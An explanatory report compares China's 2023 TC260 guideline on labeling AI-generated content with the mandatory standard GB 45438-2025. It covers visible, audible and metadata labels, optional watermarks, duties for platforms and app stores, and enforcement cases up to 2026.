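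The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, came out on 28 February 2025. Both documents took effect on 1 September, which gave companies more than five months to prepare.

### What the standard changed

The following table compares the guideline, as Inside Privacy describes it, with the full text of GB 45438-2025.

| Item | 2023 guideline | GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Advisory | Mandatory |
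| Who must act | Providers of generative AI | Providers, and services that carry the content |
| Wording | A notice such as "Generated by AI" | "AI" or "artificial intelligence", plus "generated" or "synthesized" |
| Text | Notice or faint watermark in the display area | Notice or small "AI" mark in the text; separate rules for the interface |
| Text height on images and video | 20 pixels, or 0.3% of the area | 5% of the shortest side |
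| Duration in video | None known | At least 2 seconds, from the opening picture |
| Audio | No audible label | Spoken label or Morse rhythm |
| Virtual scenes | Not covered | Notice in the opening picture |
| Metadata | Three fields | Seven fields |
| Watermark hidden in the content | Expected in images, audio and video | Permitted, not required |
| Switch from a person to an AI | Notice at the handover | No equivalent rule |

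The guideline called for a notice on every generated image. Article 4 of the Measures requires visible labels only for the services in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which are those that could confuse the public. Conventus Law inferred from the draft that non-human sounds and images without faces would probably not need a visible label. An appendix to the final standard makes this reading harder to defend, because its typical examples of services that may cause confusion include text-to-image, music and text-to-video generators. But the appendix is informative, not binding, so the provider of a harmless wallpaper generator could still argue for omitting the label.

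### Larger notices on images and video

The new height rule is much stricter for ordinary pictures. The table gives the minimum height for the six-character notice 人工智能生成 ("generated by artificial intelligence"). For the guideline, it uses whichever of the two tests is easier to meet.

| Picture (pixels) | 2023 guideline | GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 12 | 26 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 20 | 52 |
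| 1920 × 1080 | 20 | 54 |
| 3840 × 2160 | 20 | 108 |

A percentage also solves the guideline's problem with large pictures. When a phone shrinks the largest frame in the table to 1,080 pixels wide, the notice is still about 30 pixels tall.

When the shortest side is under 400 pixels, the 5% rule sets a minimum text size below 20 pixels. This is still usually stricter than the guideline, whose area test permitted very small text on small pictures. For this six-character notice, the guideline requires larger text only if the picture is also more than five times as long as it is wide. On a web banner of 1,000 × 150 pixels, for example, the guideline's minimum is about 9 pixels and the standard's is 7.5.

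For images and video, the standard requires a legible typeface but does not mention color, although it does for text and interfaces. A low-contrast label could therefore satisfy the standard's wording but would probably still break the Measures, which require a prominent label.

The two-second minimum for video means that the label on a ten-minute video can disappear after 0.3% of the running time, and cutting the opening removes it. Article 4 of the Measures also requires a notice in a suitable place around the video player, but that notice is not part of the clip and is lost when the clip is copied elsewhere.

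### Labels that listeners can hear

The standard adds audible labels, which the guideline omitted. A provider can use either a spoken label or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The spoken label is read at normal speed, which the standard puts at about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute, so the six-character notice takes between 2.25 and 3 seconds.

Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, explained the choice in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Yu argues that some recordings are too short for a spoken label and that the rhythm is more concise and distinctive. The rhythm is shorter, but its four beeps can warn only listeners who have learned what they mean.

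The label can go at the beginning, end or middle. In a conversation with a voice assistant, "beginning" and "end" refer to each exchange, so one announcement when the user first opens the app isn't enough.

The Measures also let providers put the notice on the screen instead of in the sound or text. An on-screen notice does not stay with content that leaves the service, so when a service offers a download, copy or export function, the resulting file, such as a document exported from a chatbot, must contain a visible or audible label. The rule does not clearly cover text that a user selects and pastes elsewhere, since the provider does not give the user a file.

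### Seven metadata fields

The new metadata record has room for both the company that generated the content and the platform that distributed it. In this example, all the values are invented:

`{"AIGC": {"Label": "1", "ContentProducer": "ExampleAI", "ProduceID": "IMG-000127", "ReservedCode1": "", "ContentPropagator": "ExampleSite", "PropagateID": "P-55831", "ReservedCode2": ""}}`

The "Label" field is 1 for content that is AI-generated, 2 for content that may be AI-generated, and 3 for content suspected of being AI-generated. The two "ID" fields hold the numbers that the producer and the platform each assign to the item. When the producer first writes the record, it also enters its own name and number in the platform's fields. The mandatory standard drops the guideline's "Time" field, so an investigator must get the time of generation from the company's logs.

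A file should contain only one such record, which names only the latest platform. If a user posts an image on one site and someone else reposts it on another, the second site's name replaces the first's. According to Yu, a complete history would help investigators trace content, but it isn't kept because platforms would have to store, process and transmit more data.

The reserved fields partly address the guideline's weakness against forgery. A provider can use "ReservedCode1" for security information, and the standard gives a digital signature as an example. Software could then detect changes to the signed data. However, the protection is optional, so someone who adds a false record to a genuine photograph can leave the field blank without raising suspicion.

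### Why watermarks became optional

Article 5 of the Measures encourages watermarks. The standard permits them, but an appendix states that they are not required. Yu's official explanation is that watermarking is robust but too complex for many small and medium-sized websites and platforms, so after consultation the drafters chose visible labels and metadata, which are only moderately difficult to implement.

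This reasoning is convincing for platforms, which would have needed a way to read every provider's watermark, but weaker for the companies that run the largest generators. The CAC could have required watermarks from those companies alone, and Yu does not explain why it did not.

The decision mainly hurts investigators, who now depend on a voluntary watermark when an image has lost its notice and metadata. The guideline's watermarks might not have survived either, but under it every provider was at least expected to add one. Yu lists watermarking among the techniques the authorities intend to develop further.

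### Checks by platforms and app stores

The guideline ended with the company that generated the content. Article 6 of the Measures extends the duty to social media and other services that distribute it. The platform must check the metadata of what users post, and place a prominent notice around the content according to what it finds:

| Evidence | Notice to the public | Metadata value |
|---|---|---|
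| The metadata identify the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares it | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

In each case, the platform also adds its own name or code and an item number to the file. It must give users a way to declare AI-generated content and remind them to do so.

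The three levels depend on the type of evidence, not on a calculated probability. Oddly, an image gets a weaker notice if the user admits to making it with AI than if its metadata, which may be forged, identifies it as AI-generated. The Measures also do not specify how strong the "traces" must be before a platform reports a suspicion, so part of the European companies' question remains unanswered.

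According to Yu, platforms have no obligation to detect AI-generated content, because their ability to recognize it varies. They must read metadata, but the third row of the table will rarely apply to a platform that runs no detector. An image that has lost its metadata can then appear without any notice unless the user declares that it is AI-generated.

Article 10 requires users to declare AI-generated content. It also forbids anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, or supplying tools to do so. Under Article 9, a provider may lawfully supply a copy without a visible label, for example to a film editor who needs a clean picture, if the user agreement sets out the user's responsibilities. The provider must keep records of the recipient for at least six months. This exception does not cover labels in metadata.

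App stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and check their labeling documents. Article 12 requires providers to submit similar material when they register algorithms or undergo security assessments. TC260 had proposed making labeling part of the approval process in this way in October 2023, and Article 12 made it mandatory.

### The practice guidelines of 2025

TC260 continued to issue practice guidelines, now as technical supplements to the mandatory standard. The first, on codes for service providers, came out alongside the standard, as Geopolitechs noted at the time. The codes are useful because metadata values under the standard should consist mainly of single-byte characters, such as Latin letters and digits. A company with a Chinese name therefore needs a code or a Latin spelling.

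Six more guidelines followed in August 2025, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). They cover metadata in text, image, audio and video files, the protection of metadata, and a framework for detecting AI-generated content. Engineers needed the file-specific guidance because adding a metadata field to a video file works differently from adding one to a text document. But MLex reported the announcement on 29 August, three days before the rules took effect, so companies that had waited for the guidance had almost no time to change their software.

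### Compliance and enforcement to December 2026

By the first week of September 2025, several large companies, including Tencent, Douyin, Weibo and DeepSeek, had announced how they would comply, according to Linklaters' *China: dual-track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development* (2025).

Yu's article contains the fullest official figures. Four months after the rules took effect, the main generators had labeled more than 150 billion items and supplied over a billion labeled files. Platforms such as Douyin, Bilibili and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million items. Yu concludes that mainstream services had largely complied.

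These totals show that companies built labeling systems and used them on a very large scale. They don't show how much AI-generated content went unlabeled, which is the figure needed to judge compliance. Nobody seems to have published an independent test, for example by posting AI-generated files on the main platforms and counting how many received a notice. TC260's secretariat surveyed internet users a month after the rules began and found that 76.4% had clearly noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels worked as a warning. Because the survey relied on what users noticed, it doesn't measure how many labels were missing.

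The CAC's enforcement totals are hard to interpret for a different reason: they come from a national campaign that covers fake news, impersonation, violent content and harm to children. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on 2 September that the campaign had removed over 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These figures are for the second phase. The first phase, which began in April, had led to action against over 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). None of the seven groups of examples the CAC gives in 新華网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) consists of missing labels alone.

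A separate campaign on short videos mostly concerned labels identifying staged scenes as fiction. From May to July 2026, platforms removed 241,000 videos, acted against 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, according to 科技日报's *短视频内容标注不规范？中央网信办从严处置* (2026). In the published cases, people staged scenes, such as a single father delivering food with a child, without disclosing that they were fiction. The totals therefore cannot be used to count missing AI labels.

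The clearest case under the Labeling Measures dates from 15 September 2026. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a company in Sichuan whose program on the messaging app WeChat offered AI chat and image generation. The company had added neither visible labels nor metadata, and its exported content also lacked visible labels. The regulator ordered the program offline. The company had also skipped a required security assessment, so the case does not show that missing labels alone would have led to removal.

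Enforcement may have reached larger companies too. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC penalized ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its content generator Jimeng AI for labeling violations. This report is secondhand, and the CAC's own account of the violations and penalties would be firmer evidence.

### The status of the 2023 guideline

TC260 does not appear to have formally withdrawn the guideline. Digital Policy Alert lists it as adopted and records no later event. The foreword to GB 45438-2025 does not list any document that the standard replaces, but this is weak evidence because the guideline was never a national standard. Yu's history of the labeling system goes from the 2023 Interim Measures to the 2025 Labeling Measures without mentioning the guideline.

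The mandatory standard has replaced the 2023 guideline for most purposes. A provider that still used the three-field metadata record, or 20-pixel notices on full high-definition video, would break a mandatory rule. Keeping the old record beside the new one is also risky, since the standard allows only one AI label in a file's metadata.

The guideline's rules on watermarks and on the handover from a person to an AI have no replacement in the standard. A provider that chooses to add a watermark can still use the 2023 figures for cropped images and short excerpts.
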